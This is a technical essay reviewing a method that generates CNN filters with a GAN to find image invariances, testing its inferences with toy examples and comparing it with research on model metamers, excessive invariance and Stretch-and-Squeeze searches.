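Filters with different weights can also do the same thing. If a channel in the layer below is always zero, the weights that multiply it can take any value without affecting the output. If batch normalization recomputes its statistics for the new activations, doubling a filter's weights has no lasting effect. The network Q, which recovers the code from the activations, does not reward the generator for the first kind of variation, but nothing in the training penalizes it. Plotting distances between activations, or between the network's final outputs, would have been more informative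 than plotting distances between weights.

Kilcher and colleagues also show some of the generated fourth-layer filters as pictures. Each filter has a separate array of weights for every channel of the layer below, too many to show at once, so they summed a third of the channels together. The pictures give an impression of the filters, but opposite changes in two channels that were summed together would cancel out.

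Variety and accuracy together don't establish Kilcher and colleagues' conclusion that they have "truly captured the invariances of the data" for the classification task. A generator could pass both checks without having learned anything about handwriting if it took the real filters and added a small random pattern determined by the code. Its filters would form a cluster around each real one. Averaging ten banks would remove about two thirds of the added noise, and retraining the later layers would compensate for much of the rest. This is a realistic possibility, because added noise did as well as three of the four weight generators that Zeng and colleagues examined. Repeating both checks with noisy copies of the real filters, as far from the originals as the generated filters are, would show whether the trained generator does any better.

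### Missing measurements and later reception

Kilcher and colleagues don't report which label the original network gives to the matched images. This is the most important omission and the easiest to fix, because finding the labels takes only one pass through the network per image. The paper also omits the matching errors, the range ξ and the weights of the prior. Without the last two, nobody can reproduce a particular grid from the paper alone.

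All the experiments use greyscale digits, and Kilcher and colleagues leave colour images to future work. They also suggest using the generator for transfer learning, a new kind of pooling layer, and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images under the same labels). Augmentation would depend heavily on the missing labels, because if some matched images of a 4 had turned into a 9, training on them as 4s would teach the classifier a mistake.

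An anonymous version of *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* was under review for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. The paper is not in ICLR's list of that year's conference papers or among the 337 accepted papers in ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018*, which include a different paper by Kilcher and Hofmann, written with Aurelien Lucchi. It could have been rejected, moved to the workshop track or withdrawn. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* counts 496 rejections, 90 workshop papers and 60 withdrawals among 1,013 submissions.

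## Whether a matched image is one the network treats as the same

*Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* presents its matched images as examples of what the trained network ignores. But each match compares the activations of two generated filter banks, neither of which is in the trained network, so any conclusion about the unmodified network needs further assumptions.

### Three premises

Let h be all the layers after the chosen one, so that h turns activations into an answer. Let r(x) be the activations that the real filters produce for image x. The unmodified network's answer to x is then h(r(x)). As before, z is the original code, z_k is the changed code, and x' is the matched image. The argument needs the following:

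1. The match is exact, so a(x'|z_k) = a(x|z).
2. The later layers give x' the same answer under both generated banks, so h(a(x'|z)) = h(a(x'|z_k)).
3. The real filters behave like G(z) on both images, so h(r(x)) = h(a(x|z)) and h(r(x')) = h(a(x'|z)).

Together they give

h(r(x')) = h(a(x'|z)) = h(a(x'|z_k)) = h(a(x|z)) = h(r(x))

The first and last steps use premise 3, the second uses premise 2, and the third uses premise 1. So the real network gives the same answer for x' as for x.

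This is output invariance. Layer invariance would require r(x') = r(x), which doesn't follow. One could strengthen premises 2 and 3 to concern activations instead of answers, but premise 2 would then mean that changing the filters has no effect on x', so x' would already match x under the original code and there would have been no need to change the code.

The search works towards the exact match in premise 1 but may not reach it. If the match is close, the network may still assign the same label. Suppose the highest class score exceeds the second highest by 6, and a change of one unit in the activations can shrink that lead by at most 3. Then any mismatch smaller than 2 units leaves the label unchanged.

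Premises 2 and 3 together require G(z_k) to behave like the real filters on x'. The MNIST accuracy test provides little evidence of this, because it averaged ten banks and retrained the later layers. Even a better test on ordinary digits would not be enough, because x' is found by a search, which may select images where the generated and real filters behave differently far more often than random choice would. Suppose each generated bank, inserted alone into the otherwise unmodified network, gave the usual answer for 97% of digits. The conclusion would then fail for at most 6% of randomly chosen digits, 3% for each of the two banks involved, but it could fail for a larger share of matched images.

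### A matched image with the opposite class

Premise 2 can fail completely even when the generator has trained perfectly and the match is exact. In one example, each image has three pixels, (c, s, 1), where c and s are each 1 or −1 at random. The class is c. The real layer outputs (c, s), and the later layers use only the first number.

Suppose the generator has two equally likely codes. Under code +, its filters output the first and third pixels, (c, 1), and under code − they output the negatives, (−c, −1). The first output is 1 or −1 with equal probability under either code, and the second depends only on the code. All four combinations of 1 and −1 are therefore equally common in the mixture, as they are in the real activations, so the discriminator D can't do better than ½. Q, the network that recovers the code, can determine it from the second output without error.

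The image (1, 1, 1) has the profile (1, 1) under code +. An image has that profile under code − only if its first and third pixels are both −1. The second pixel has no effect, so gradient descent leaves it unchanged and returns (−1, 1, −1). The match is exact, but c has changed sign, and the unmodified network correctly gives the new image the opposite class. The network uses only c, but a reader who took the grid at face value would conclude that it ignores c.

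A good natural-image prior would reject (−1, 1, −1) in the original example, because the third pixel of every real image is 1. The example still works if the third pixel is −1 in a tenth of the images, independently of the other two. The mixture of activations still matches the real distribution exactly, because the two codes' outputs balance each other. Q now identifies the code correctly nine times out of ten, which amounts to 0.37 of the possible 0.69 nats. The matched image (−1, 1, −1) now occurs in the data set, so no prior based on that data set could rule it out.

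The objection does point to a more general problem. If the match is exact, Q receives the same activations for x' under z_k as for x under z, so it must give the same estimate of the code. If that estimate is right for x, its error for x' is the full distance between the two codes. The more reliably Q recovers the code from ordinary images, the less ordinary an exactly matched image has to be, unless the step is smaller than Q's usual error. Training rewards Q and the generator for making the code recoverable, which makes natural-looking exact matches rarer.

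### A case in which the inference works

The inference does hold for the rotating two-pixel filters used earlier, provided that G(0) is the real bank and the later layers depend only on the length of the activation vector. At z = 0, the image (3, 4) has the profile (3, 4), which has length 5. After a quarter turn, the filters are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the matched image is (−4, 3). It also has length 5, so the network gives the same answer for both images. Varying z over a full turn produces every image of length 5, which is exactly the set of images the network treats as the same.

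The table follows both examples through the argument. Each arrow leads from the activations to the answer.

| Image and filters | Class-flip example | Rotation example |
|---|---|---|
| x, real filters | (1, 1) → 1 | (3, 4) → 5 |
| x, G(z) | (1, 1) → 1 | (3, 4) → 5 |
| x', G(z_k) | (1, 1) → 1 | (3, 4) → 5 |
| x', G(z) | (−1, −1) → −1 | (−4, 3) → 5 |
| x', real filters | (−1, 1) → −1 | (−4, 3) → 5 |

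The matches are equally good in both columns. The difference lies in h, which is not used to train the generator or search for a match. If the layers of a digit classifier after the chosen layer were replaced with new ones that sort digits into odd and even, the same random draws would therefore produce the same grids. If a 3 turned into a 5 in one of those grids, the new network might well ignore the change, since both digits are odd, while the original would have to distinguish the two to classify digits correctly.

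### The same problem in other uses of distribution matching

The same difficulty arises in domain adaptation, where researchers train a classifier on labelled data from one source to use on unlabelled data from another. A common approach is to transform both data sets until their distributions match. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which this fails. The source data are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and points above −½ belong to class 1. The target data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and points below 1½ belong to class 1. A single rule, "class 1 between −½ and 1½", classifies both data sets perfectly before any transformation.

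Adding 1 to every source point and subtracting 1 from every target point gives both data sets the same distribution, uniform from 0 to 1. But class 1 occupies the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. A classifier that labels a point correctly in one data set therefore mislabels the same point in the other. Its two error rates always add up to 100%, so if it learned the source perfectly, it would get every target example wrong. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls features that cause such reversals "label-flipping features" and warns that an algorithm can learn them by accident when it matches only the overall distributions.

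*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the general cause. A measure-preserving automorphism is a continuous, invertible remapping that moves individual data points but leaves their distribution unchanged. For example, replacing x with 2μ − x does this for a bell curve with mean μ. Such remappings exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions, so matching distributions can't determine which input should go with which output. In one example, several existing methods that learned to translate MNIST digits into rotated digits turned a 7 into a rotated version of some other digit.

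They address this by adding a little information about individual examples. If each input coordinate affects only a suitably limited set of output coordinates, one correctly paired input and output is enough, in theory, to identify the right translation. In practice, they find that up to ten pairs are usually enough for images of 128 by 128 pixels.

Their theorem concerns invertible translations between data sets, so it doesn't apply directly to a filter generator. The remedy still suggests an improvement, because a filter generator can have as many pairs as it needs: the unmodified network supplies an answer for every training image. Training could penalize a generated bank whenever h gives a different answer. In the class-flip example, code − reverses every answer, so it would incur the largest possible penalty. The penalty should apply to answers rather than activations, because requiring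 the real activations for every image would prevent the filters from varying with the code.

### The best case for the grids

The MNIST grids may still be right. A generator that reverses every class is an extreme case, and there are reasons to expect a generator trained on real activations to do better. D pushes the generated activations towards the range that the later layers learned to process. The network also learned its real filters and later layers together. If the layer contains transformed copies of the same filter, as Mallat's framework proposes, and the next layer pools over them, a generator that learned to vary filters in the same way would produce changes that h ignores. Premise 2 would then hold for the same reason as in the rotation example.

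Kilcher and colleagues also restrict the search to a small neighbourhood of the starting code, whereas the class-flip example jumps between two distant filter banks. Small steps make premise 2 more likely to hold, but they do so for almost any change. For example, if the rotating filters stay but the later layers depend only on whether the first activation is positive, the network isn't invariant to rotation. If the images are spread evenly over all directions, a rotation by 1 radian then changes the label of 32% of them, but a rotation by 0.1 radians changes the label of only 3.2%. A grid of this size would pass a label check about 97% of the time without showing an invariance.

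If the network's label stays the same after a small change to the image, that means little by itself. An unchanged label is informative when the change is large enough that most others of the same size would have altered the label.

The strongest defence treats a grid as a source of hypotheses. If the 4s in several grids lean further and further to the right, the network may ignore slant in a 4. One can test this without the generator by slanting a thousand real 4s and running them through the unmodified network. Used this way, the grids don't depend on the three premises. They are useful if they suggest changes that nobody would have put on a list, and if those changes pass the test more often than changes chosen at random. Kilcher and colleagues give the grids a larger role, but this more modest one seems right on present evidence.

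### Checks on a grid

Several easy checks would show how far a particular grid can be trusted. Kilcher and colleagues report none of them, so for generated filters they are still proposals. Other researchers have run the first two on images that match under fixed filters.

**Classifying the matched image with the unmodified network** tests the conclusion directly, whether or not the premises hold. If the label changes, running the other combinations in the table above shows which premise failed. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues searched for metamers, inputs that differ from a reference image or sound but produce nearly the same activations in an unmodified network. They rejected any that the network classified differently from the reference. Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked the labels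 of their inversions. Both studies kept the filters fixed, so a sufficiently close match at one layer carries through to the network's output without premises 2 and 3. A match made with a grid of altered filters has no such guarantee, so it needs the check more.

**One test measures how much the real layer's activations change.** A raw distance between r(x) and r(x') is hard to interpret without a scale. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) provide a convenient one in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They divide the mean squared change in a model's responses by the average mean squared difference between its responses to pairs of different images from a fixed set of 100. A score of 0 means the responses are identical, and a score of 1 means they differ as much as responses to two unrelated images do on average.

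Both worked examples score 1 on this scale. In the class-flip example, the real activations move from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), a squared distance of 4, which is also the average for two randomly drawn images. In the rotation example, the squared distance and the average are both 50 if the images are spread evenly around the circle of radius 5. The layer is therefore about as far from invariant as it could be in both examples, although the network's answer stays the same in one of them. This check can show that a layer is invariant, but only the label check can distinguish the two examples.

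An average can hide a poor match, so the whole distribution is worth checking. Feather and colleagues required the match at the chosen layer to be far better, on three separate measures, than the match between random pairs of training examples. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) similarly compares the distribution of distances between references and their metamers with that between different references.

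The results of Ono and colleagues are another reason not to assume that a match survives a change of model. They built models that predict the responses of people's visual cortex to photographs, using 80 image networks from 15 families, such as ResNet and VGG. For each photograph and family, they searched for an image that preserved the predictions of all the models in that family. The average score was worse when models from other families evaluated the images (0.413) than when models from the same family did (0.087), even though all the models had learned to predict the same kind of brain data. Two filter banks from one generator probably differ much less than two families of networks do, but the difference needs to be measured.

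The centre cell is worth inspecting because it shows the effect of the prior alone. If the unmodified network already gives the image there a different label from the original digit, the other cells can't show how changing the filters affected the label.

**One control is to repeat the search with random filter changes of equal size.** It adds random numbers to the filters of G(z) instead of moving to G(z_k), then matches and classifies as before. The two kinds of change should have equally large effects on the activations, rather than on the weights. The resulting images should also lie about equally far from x, or one method could preserve more labels by changing the digit less. If 95 of 100 digits keep their label with generated filters and 94 do with random ones, the generator has contributed nothing. The count should be of digits rather than grid cells, because neighbouring cells are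 nearly copies of one another.

It helps to repeat the match at several strengths of the prior, because the penalty mattered so much in the tests by Nanda and colleagues. A label that stays the same at only one strength is weak evidence. It also helps to record the mismatch with the label, since a strong prior can preserve the label by keeping the image from matching at all.

### Sharing a label and being treated identically

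A matched image that passes the label check may still differ considerably from the original in its activations or class scores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish three sets of images for a given image x: those with the same activations as x at some layer, those with the same class scores, or logits, and those with the same label. Each set lies inside the next, as long as no shortcut connection bypasses the layer.

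A matched image can keep the original's label even when the network responds to the two images very differently. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 9 for "3" and 2 for "5", with all other scores negligible. The usual conversion to probabilities gives "3" a probability of 99.9%. If a matched image scores 5.1 and 5.0, the label is still "3", but its probability has fallen to 52%, and a slightly larger change to the image would probably alter the label.

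Sharing a label is also common. A ten-class classifier gives each label to roughly a tenth of all MNIST digits, and two correctly classified 3s by different writers share a label, though no one would call them equivalent. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that if any amount of change is allowed, an ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 counts as an altered version of every real 8. A claim about invariance should therefore include the size of the change and whether it preserves the activations, the scores or only the label.

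*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* searches for images that change the activations at an early stage of the network as much as possible while preserving the response of a single later unit, usually the one for a particular class. In a ResNet50, changing the raw pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, changing the activations of middle layers mainly altered texture, and changing those of late layers altered pose. So the kind of output invariance a search finds depends on where it measures the difference between images.

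The search preserved the response only approximately. For 77 class units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, the response fell by an average of 34% when the search changed the pixels. Keeping one class unit active also doesn't guarantee that the network will give the image the same label, because another class may score higher. These images are useful for showing what a unit tolerates, but they are invariances only in a looser sense than in the argument above.

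### True invariances that are faults

If a matched image passes every check and the unmodified network gives it exactly the same scores as the original, the network is invariant to the change, but that invariance may be a mistake. Jacobsen and colleagues showed how extreme such errors can get by building a classifier that loses no information before its final step. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, and running it backwards recovers the image. The classifier uses only the first few numbers as class scores, 10 for MNIST or 1,000 for ImageNet, and ignores the rest.

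An invertible network makes the search for equivalent images unnecessary. Jacobsen and colleagues took the class scores of one image and the network's remaining outputs for another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image had exactly the scores of the first image but looked like the second. On ImageNet, they could combine the appearance of almost any object with the scores of any other, and all 1,000 class probabilities stayed the same. The network was about as accurate as VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient-based search for approximate matches gave similar results on ResNet152, a standard network that can't be run backwards, so the invertible design isn't the cause.

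Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. Once a few features predict the labels well, training does little to make the network use others. They demonstrated this by adding to each MNIST digit a single pixel whose position revealed the class. A standard ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but it had become nearly invariant to the shape of the digit. When they removed the pixel from the test images, it misclassified 74% of them, although the digits were still legible.

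They then added a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make this impossible. On images without the extra pixel, the error was 35%, down from 57% for the same invertible network with ordinary training. On normal MNIST digits, changing the ignored numbers now altered only a digit's style, whereas before it could turn a digit into any other.

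Attempts to make a network more reliable can create the same fault. Tramèr and colleagues studied MNIST classifiers trained to ignore small changes to the pixels. They took a digit, found the training image from another class that matched it best after small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the digit. Changing 20 pixels turned one 3 into a 5, but overly invariant models still classified it as a 3.

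For 87% of test images, one of the classifiers gave the correct label and would provably keep it if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. Because of its provable invariance, the classifier agreed with people on only 60% of the images that an automatic procedure had altered within this limit, and on 12% of those altered by hand.

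A grid therefore needs two sets of labels, one from the unmodified network and one from people who haven't seen the original digit.

| | People still see the same digit | People see a different digit |
|---|---|---|
| **Network keeps its label** | Harmless invariance | Excessive invariance |
| **Network changes its label** | Excessive sensitivity | No invariance, and a reasonable response |

The class-flip example belongs in the bottom right cell, although its grid would suggest one of the top two. The top right cell is the most useful for improving a classifier because it contains errors that accuracy on ordinary test digits may never reveal, such as when a 4 has visibly become a 9 but the network still classifies it as a 4.

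## Images that match when the filters stay fixed

A metamer search keeps the trained network's filters fixed. If a new image exactly reproduces a layer's activations to the original image, the layer is by construction invariant to the differences between the two. This inference doesn't require the extra assumptions that the grids need.

### Metamers and profile matching

The word "metamer" comes from research on colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. For people, the test is whether a viewer mistakes one thing for the other. For example, in *Generating Metamers of Human Scene Understanding*, Raina, Leite and colleagues (2026) let people look at a scene and generated a new version of it from the spots where their eyes had rested. They counted the new image as a metamer if the viewer judged it to be the same as the original.

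For a network, the activations decide. If Φ(x) again stands for the unmodified network's activations at the chosen layer, another image, x', is a metamer of x at that layer if

Φ(x') = Φ(x), with x' ≠ x

The two images may look completely different to people. Profile matching instead requires a(x'|z_k) = a(x|z), with different filters on the two sides. The two conditions would be the same if z_k equaled z and G(z) were the layer's real filter bank.

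A metamer search usually starts from random noise because, with unchanged filters, x already matches its own activations exactly, and a search that starts at x without a prior never leaves it. Kilcher and colleagues can start from x because changing the filters creates a mismatch for the search to remove.

In the two-pixel example, the search that ended at (0.4, 2.2) found a metamer of (1, 1), because the filter (2, 1) gives 3 for both. For profile matching, suppose the filter changes to (2.2, 1), which gives 3.2 for (1, 1). Descent from (1, 1) brings the output back to 3 at about (0.925, 0.966). The original filter gives 2.82 for this image, so it isn't a metamer of (1, 1).

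### What people can recognise

Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, found that people could recognise metamers from the early layers of image and sound networks but not those from deep layers. Feather and colleagues tested many more networks and training methods in a larger 2023 study.

The researchers took 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as cat, knife and truck. For each one, they recorded the activations A at a chosen stage of a network, then adjusted an image of random noise over 24,000 steps to minimise ‖A − A'‖/‖A‖, where A' is the new image's activations. They used no natural-image prior, to test whether the network's activations alone would lead to a recognisable picture.

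A noise image leaves many units inactive, so the search could get stuck, as it did for the rotating filters with ReLU. Feather and colleagues therefore computed the gradient at the matched layer as if its ReLU were always active. In the rotation example, this would let the search continue from (1, 0.05) to the exact match.

In networks with shortcut connections, they matched only stages where all the branches come together, so that a match would carry through to the output. They still checked the network's label for each metamer, but very few images that matched well enough failed this check. With a grid of altered filters, images could often fail the same check even if every match were perfect.

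Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had identified 89% of natural photographs, and the online participants did at least as well. Metamers from early stages were easy to recognise, largely because they looked like the original photographs. Recognition fell with depth in all ten standard networks and was close to chance at the last stages. The networks classified these images as well as they did the photographs.

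Many of the late-layer metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results when people tried to identify the word in a matched sound. These are cases of excessive invariance, as defined in the earlier table of labels.

The test can reveal a fault, but passing it doesn't show that a network is good. A layer that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original image, which everyone can recognise, yet it would have learned nothing about objects. The search also doesn't sample the equivalence set evenly, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. Finding an unrecognisable metamer therefore proves that the set contains such images, but gives little indication of how common they are.

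### Why adversarial training helps

Training without labels didn't solve the problem, and neither did training on pictures with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable in all five image networks that Feather and colleagues tested. A smoothness penalty in the search helped less than adversarial training, and training on random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones didn't help.

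Late metamers from adversarially trained networks were still harder to recognise than photographs. Nanda and colleagues found near-perfect scores for such networks, but their participants compared each image with other pictures on display, which is much easier than naming the object after a brief glimpse.

The benefit doesn't seem to come from adversarial robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One smooths its activations before pooling downsamples them, which reduces the shift problem described at the beginning. The other starts with fixed filters modelled on the visual cortex and was trained with added noise. People recognised the first network's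 metamers much more often, mainly those from intermediate stages.

A network that resists adversarial changes keeps the right label for images that people can't distinguish from the original photograph. It may also give that label, and even the same activations, to a pattern of noise. Adversarial training encourages the resistance but doesn't directly prevent the match with noise.

### Invariances that other networks don't share

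If a network ignores a change because the task makes it irrelevant, other networks trained on the same task should tend to ignore it too. Feather and colleagues tested this by giving each network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50, but did better with those from adversarially trained versions of the same architecture. Across 219 stages of the image networks, people largely recognised the same metamers as the other networks did.

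Many of the invariances in the late layers therefore seem to be specific to one trained network. Architecture alone can't explain them, because changing only the training made the metamers transfer better.

Matching several networks at once should remove some of these quirks, because the image must then lie in all their equivalence sets. For example, the filters (2, 1) and (1, 2) each have many metamers of (1, 1), but none in common. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* applied this idea to groups of three or four image networks, switching to the next network every ten steps of the search.

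At 80% of the networks' depth, metamers for a single network were unrecognisable, while those for a group of convolutional networks were recognisable and looked fairly natural. No people took part, so "recognisable" means that networks gave the metamer the same label as the reference. A group of vision transformers produced images that looked unnatural and were unrecognisable. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that still scored poorly on recognition.

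Adding networks also adds equations, which would bring the image closer to the reference even if the networks had nothing relevant in common. Matching four transformers failed, which suggests that the number of equations isn't the whole explanation. A stricter control would match one network at several layers, using about as many activations in total as the group of networks.

### Transfer between families of networks

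Ono and colleagues measured transfer on a larger scale, using 9,000 metamers that preserve predicted brain activity rather than the activations of an image classifier. They predicted the activity of small volumes of visual cortex by reducing each network's features to 256 numbers and fitting a linear model. Combining 80 networks from 15 families with eight people and two brain areas gave 1,280 models.

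Each search started from noise and minimised the average error across all the models in one family. The transfer score is the negative of the scaled change in response described earlier, so −1 corresponds to the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The score averaged −0.087 within the family used to produce the metamer and −0.413 for other families.

The families therefore share some invariances, or the second score would be near −1. But an image that one family can hardly distinguish from the target is often clearly different for another. Ono and colleagues point out that a higher score within the family is expected, because its own models guided the search. Most of the comparisons used models fitted to a different person's brain, which changed the final linear step but not the underlying image networks. Leaving one network out of the search and testing the metamer on it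 would show whether the whole family shares the invariance or only the networks used in the search.

Transfer also depended on direction. Metamers from the VGG family preserved other families' predictions relatively well, while metamers from other families changed VGG's predictions more. The reverse was true for MobileNet, a family of small networks designed for phones. This could happen if one family retains more information than another. For example, any image that matches the original under the filters (2, 1) and (1, 2) also matches it under (2, 1) alone, but an image that matches under (2, 1) may not match under (1, 2).

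Ono and colleagues also give a less interesting possibility. The families contain between one and 15 networks, so some metamers had to match more models than others. Every search stopped after 800 steps, so some metamers also matched less closely. The measured invariances include whatever the reduction to 256 numbers and the linear model discard. The results are good evidence that an invariance found in one network may be absent from another, but weaker evidence that the architecture is the cause.

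The same caution applies to the MNIST grids, which come from a single trained classifier. Retraining the classifier from different random weights, with a new filter generator, would show which changes are due to the task and which are specific to that network.

### Metamers of graphs

The method also works on data that people can't look at directly. A graph neural network processes nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations, and computes each node's activations from the features of that node and its neighbours. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the links fixed and, starting from random features, searched for ones that reproduced the first layer's activations.

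On Cora, a collection of linked papers, the cosine similarity between the new features and the originals was 0.11, yet a standard graph convolutional network gave 96.4% of the nodes the same label as before. The earlier null-space count helps explain this, because a layer with few independent outputs doesn't respond to changes in many directions of a node's features. A wider hidden layer can have more independent outputs, and Xu and colleagues found that their measure of excessive invariance improved when they widened it from 16 to 64 units. The mismatch between features and labels got worse at deeper layers, as in image networks.

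When Xu and colleagues varied the links instead of the features, the search ended with graphs very similar to the originals, but only about 80% of the labels matched. They conclude that structural metamers don't exist for the two architectures they tested, which goes too far. The experiment shows only that gradient descent didn't find any in the graphs they used, where a link is either present or absent and can't change gradually. Six nodes with identical features, for example, can form either one ring of six or two separate rings of three. Every node has two neighbours identical to itself in both graphs, so both architectures compute the same activations for the two graphs.

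Xu and colleagues also looked for invariances specific to one architecture by retraining networks on each other's metamers and testing them on the original data. They describe severe failures for some combinations, but all the accuracies they report are between 71% and 78%. Networks trained on the original features scored between 76% and 78%, so the evidence for architecture-specific invariances is much weaker here than for image networks.

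### Stretching the image while holding a response

A metamer search preserves a layer's activations and leaves it to chance how far the image moves. Stretch-and-Squeeze, the method in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, makes this distance an explicit goal. If x₀ is the reference image, a(x) the activations at an earlier stage and u(x) the response of a single later unit, the search tries to

maximise ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ and minimise |u(x) − u(x₀)|

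The earlier stage can also be the image itself, in which case a(x) is the list of pixel values.

These goals conflict, and adding them would require choosing a weight, like the one that balances the mismatch against the natural-image prior. Stretch-and-Squeeze avoids that choice by comparing images on each goal separately. One image beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Unbeaten images rank first, with priority given to those that best preserve the unit's response.

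The search works as follows:

1. Draw 50 codes of 4,096 numbers each. An image generator trained on natural pictures turns every code into an image.
2. Run the images through the unmodified network and measure both quantities.
3. Rank the images and use the best 30% to adjust the distribution from which the next codes come.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds.

This is an evolutionary search, so it needs only the network's responses, not gradients. Like Kilcher and colleagues' method, it changes latent codes, but its codes produce images and the filters stay fixed.

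In the main experiment, the researchers ran the search ten times for each of the 77 class units. The reference was an artificial image that excited the unit as strongly as possible. When the search increased pixel distance, the images ended up an average of 271 from the reference, on a scale where an all-black and an all-white image are 388 apart. The unit's response fell by an average of 34% from its artificial peak, but most of the altered images still excited the unit more than 99.9% of natural images did.

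The most extreme rotations, shifts and rescalings that the researchers tried changed the pixels less than the matched images did, but weakened the response more. This supports Kilcher and colleagues' motivating idea that a trained network tolerates changes that a list of standard transformations would miss.

### Comparing the stages with the MNIST grids

When the search stretched the first of the three stages, the images changed mainly in brightness and contrast. Stretching the second mainly changed texture, and stretching the third mainly changed pose. These labels are approximate, but the images differed enough that a simple classifier could tell from an image which stage the search had stretched, with more than 80% accuracy.

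The order resembles that of the MNIST grids, which went from brightness and stroke width in the second layer to shape in the fourth. However, the grid images have to restore the response at the chosen layer, whereas Stretch-and-Squeeze changes that response as much as possible and applies its constraint to a unit in a later layer.

The way the method measures distance may also explain part of the result for pixels. Raising every value in a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a distance of 194 from the original. Moving an object that covers 5% of the picture and differs from its background by 0.5 changes at most 10% of the pixels, which produces a distance of at most about 61. A search for the largest pixel distance will therefore favour changing the overall brightness over moving the object, even if the unit is equally insensitive to both changes.

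Stretch-and-Squeeze also suggests that two coordinates are too few to describe what a unit in a large network tolerates. The researchers collected 500 images per stage for a unit that responds to chickadees, and estimated that the images varied along roughly 10 to 30 independent directions, depending on the stage. Fewer may well be enough for a unit in a digit classifier, but nobody has run this analysis on the network used for the grids.

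### Opposite trends in standard and robust networks

For the human test, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* used photographs from 12 categories as references. Twenty-five people saw each image for 50 milliseconds and chose a category. They recognised images from the adversarially trained ResNet50 more often than images from the standard ResNet50, regardless of which stage the search had stretched.

Images for the adversarially trained network were easiest to recognise when the search had stretched the pixels and became harder to recognise when it had stretched deeper layers. For the standard network, stretching the late layer gave the most recognisable images. The advantage of adversarial training therefore shrank with depth.

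The researchers also made metamers from the same photographs and gave both kinds of image to other networks. The table shows how often six adversarially trained networks classified the images correctly among 12 categories, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. It also gives the distance from the reference at the chosen stage, as a percentage of the average distance between two photographs of the same class.

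| Network and stage | Metamers recognised | Stretched images recognised | Distance of metamers | Distance of stretched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 99% | 22% | 1% | 196% |
| Standard, middle layer | 88% | 26% | 66% | 131% |
| Standard, late layer | 12% | 64% | 93% | 223% |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 99% | 94% | 1% | 198% |
| Adversarially trained, middle layer | 99% | 86% | 3% | 185% |
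| Adversarially trained, late layer | 99% | 89% | 3% | 170% |

In the standard network, metamers become much harder to recognise with depth, while stretched images become easier. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* attributes this to the different goals of the two searches, but the searches also differ in their priors. Every stretched image comes from a generator trained on natural pictures, whereas the metamer search could set each pixel freely. The researchers note that the generator seems to pull the images strongly towards natural statistics. Running the metamer search through the same generator would show how much of the gap between 12% and 64% is due to the difference in priors.

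A metamer should be very close to its reference at the matched layer. This holds in the adversarially trained network, but in the late layer of the standard network, the supposed metamers are 93% as far from their references as another photograph of the same class, so they hardly match at all. The 12% in that row is therefore weak evidence about true metamers. This poor match doesn't undermine the human results of Feather and colleagues, because their images generally produced activations that correlated with their targets at close to 1.

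The downward trend for robust networks may also depend on the kind of adversarial training. The network in the human test was trained to resist changes of limited total length, while another ResNet50 was trained to resist changes that were small in every pixel. Other networks trained the same way as this second ResNet50 recognised its stretched images just as well or better when the search moved to deeper layers. That comparison did not include people.

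### Near and distant equivalents

A metamer has almost the same activations as its reference at the matched layer, even if its pixels look like noise. A stretched image has very different activations from its reference at the chosen stage, and only a later response stays similar. We can therefore use the two kinds of image to answer different questions.

Suppose the first stage passes on both pixels unchanged and a later unit computes 2x₁ + x₂. The reference (1, 1) has no metamers at the first stage, because no other image produces the activations (1, 1). But if brightness can't be negative, the most distant image that keeps the later unit at 3 is (0, 3). The metamer search correctly finds that the first stage discards nothing. The stretched image shows how much the information kept by the first stage can change without changing the later unit's output.

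Finding where a network loses information requires metamers. If a photograph and its metamer differ in colour, for example, but their activations match exactly, no later layer can recover that difference from those activations. A stretched image is more useful for finding the limits of a classifier's tolerance, especially where people would expect the answer to change. It doesn't show that the network tolerates the images in between, because the response could fall and then recover.

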